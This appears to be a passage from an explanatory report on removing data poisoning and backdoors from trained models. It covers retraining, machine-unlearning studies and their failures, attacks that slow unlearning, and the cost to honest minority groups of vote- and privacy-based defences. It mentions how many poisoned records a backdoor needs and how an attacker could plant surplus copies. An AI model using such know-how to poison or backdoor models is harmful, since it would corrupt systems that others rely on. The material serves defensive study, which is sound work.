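Retraining works only if the company finds enough of the poison. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* describes experiments in which 1% of the training data was manipulated. Removing 80% of the manipulated records and retraining still left harmful effects. Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion* that the remaining poison can bring the trigger back. If a backdoor needs 250 records, an attacker who plants 1,250 can lose 80% of them and still have enough.

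#### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain records, using less computing than retraining would. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on whether this removes the effects of poisoned records. The researchers tested eight unlearning methods on an image-classification network and on the 355-million-weight version of the language model GPT-2. They gave the methods a complete list of the poisoned records and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training.

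None of the methods worked against every attack. The simplest is to continue training on the clean data. When an attack had reduced the picture network's accuracy to 69.6%, continued training raised it to 86.7%, not far below the 89.2% from retraining. But it typically failed against attacks on particular pictures, even though the network's general accuracy looked fine.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why poisoning is hard to undo. Poisoned records seem to move a model's weights further than ordinary records do, so undoing the change takes more work. They also seem to move the weights in directions that clean records hardly affect, so training on clean records doesn't move the weights back. Experiments with simpler models supported both ideas.

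Most of the methods did well on membership inference, a common test of unlearning, but that test can miss such failures. Pawelczyk and colleagues also added faint random noise to some training records and kept a copy of the noise. After unlearning, they could still find traces of it in the models.

Another method reverses training on the poisoned records, so that the bad response becomes less likely. Suppose a program sorts news by topic, and a trigger makes it label any article "sports". Reversing the training lowers the score for "sports" but raises the scores for all the other topics, with the biggest increase for whichever was already most likely. The trigger may then make the program answer "business" instead. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, point out that a test that only counts wrong "sports" labels would miss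 this. Their own method trains the program to give the same answer with and without the trigger, so whoever uses it must know or reconstruct the trigger. They say it doesn't guarantee that the influence of the poison is gone.

Unlearning can be quick enough to try. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes a method for text-summarising models that takes 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics processor for about 1,000 poisoned records. The method restores an earlier version of the model if the quality of ordinary summaries falls too far, which protects the model's usefulness but doesn't show that the poison is gone.

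Unlearning can do better than retraining when the company has found only some of the poison. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that one method removed a simple backdoor when given only 10% of the manipulated records. But this doesn't seem typical. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing methods get much worse when the company has found less than 80% of the records it needs to remove.

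Customers can also attack the unlearning process. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes users who submit records designed to make some unlearning methods much slower, then ask the company to delete them. A company that offers to remove any customer's influence on request may therefore let an attacker run up its computing bill.

### The cost to honest minorities

A method that ignores a few malicious records will also ignore a few honest ones with the same content. The proof that 120 inserted records can't change the answer in the vote on rice doesn't depend on who wrote the records. If 100 customers truthfully report that an allergy pill took away their sense of taste, and the company splits its data into 1,000 parts, at most 100 of the models will be trained on any of these reports, and the other 900 or more can outvote them.

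Differential privacy causes a similar problem. Strobel and Shokri cite experiments in which it reduced accuracy more for smaller groups. Models seem to rely more on memorising individual records from these groups, and differential privacy suppresses memorisation. They also cite a proof that in some cases no model can meet both a strict privacy requirement and an exact standard of fairness between groups.

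A cap on each account harms most small groups far less than a vote in which they are always outnumbered, because it mainly restricts people who send a lot of data. If 5,000 customers speak a rare language, each can still have as much influence as any other customer. But the cap may hurt a group whose records come mostly from a few very active members.

The company can also collect more data from small groups, so that their records reach more of the models. That works for a rare language, but not for a rare side effect, because the company can't find more people who have it just by asking for more chats.

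A verified set is more promising for rare but important claims. The company could have a doctor check the reports about the allergy pill, then train on the confirmed ones separately and give them extra weight. This would let a few honest reports count without giving the same influence to anyone with a hundred accounts. But someone has to pay for the checks, and reports from customers who can't easily see a doctor would still be missed.
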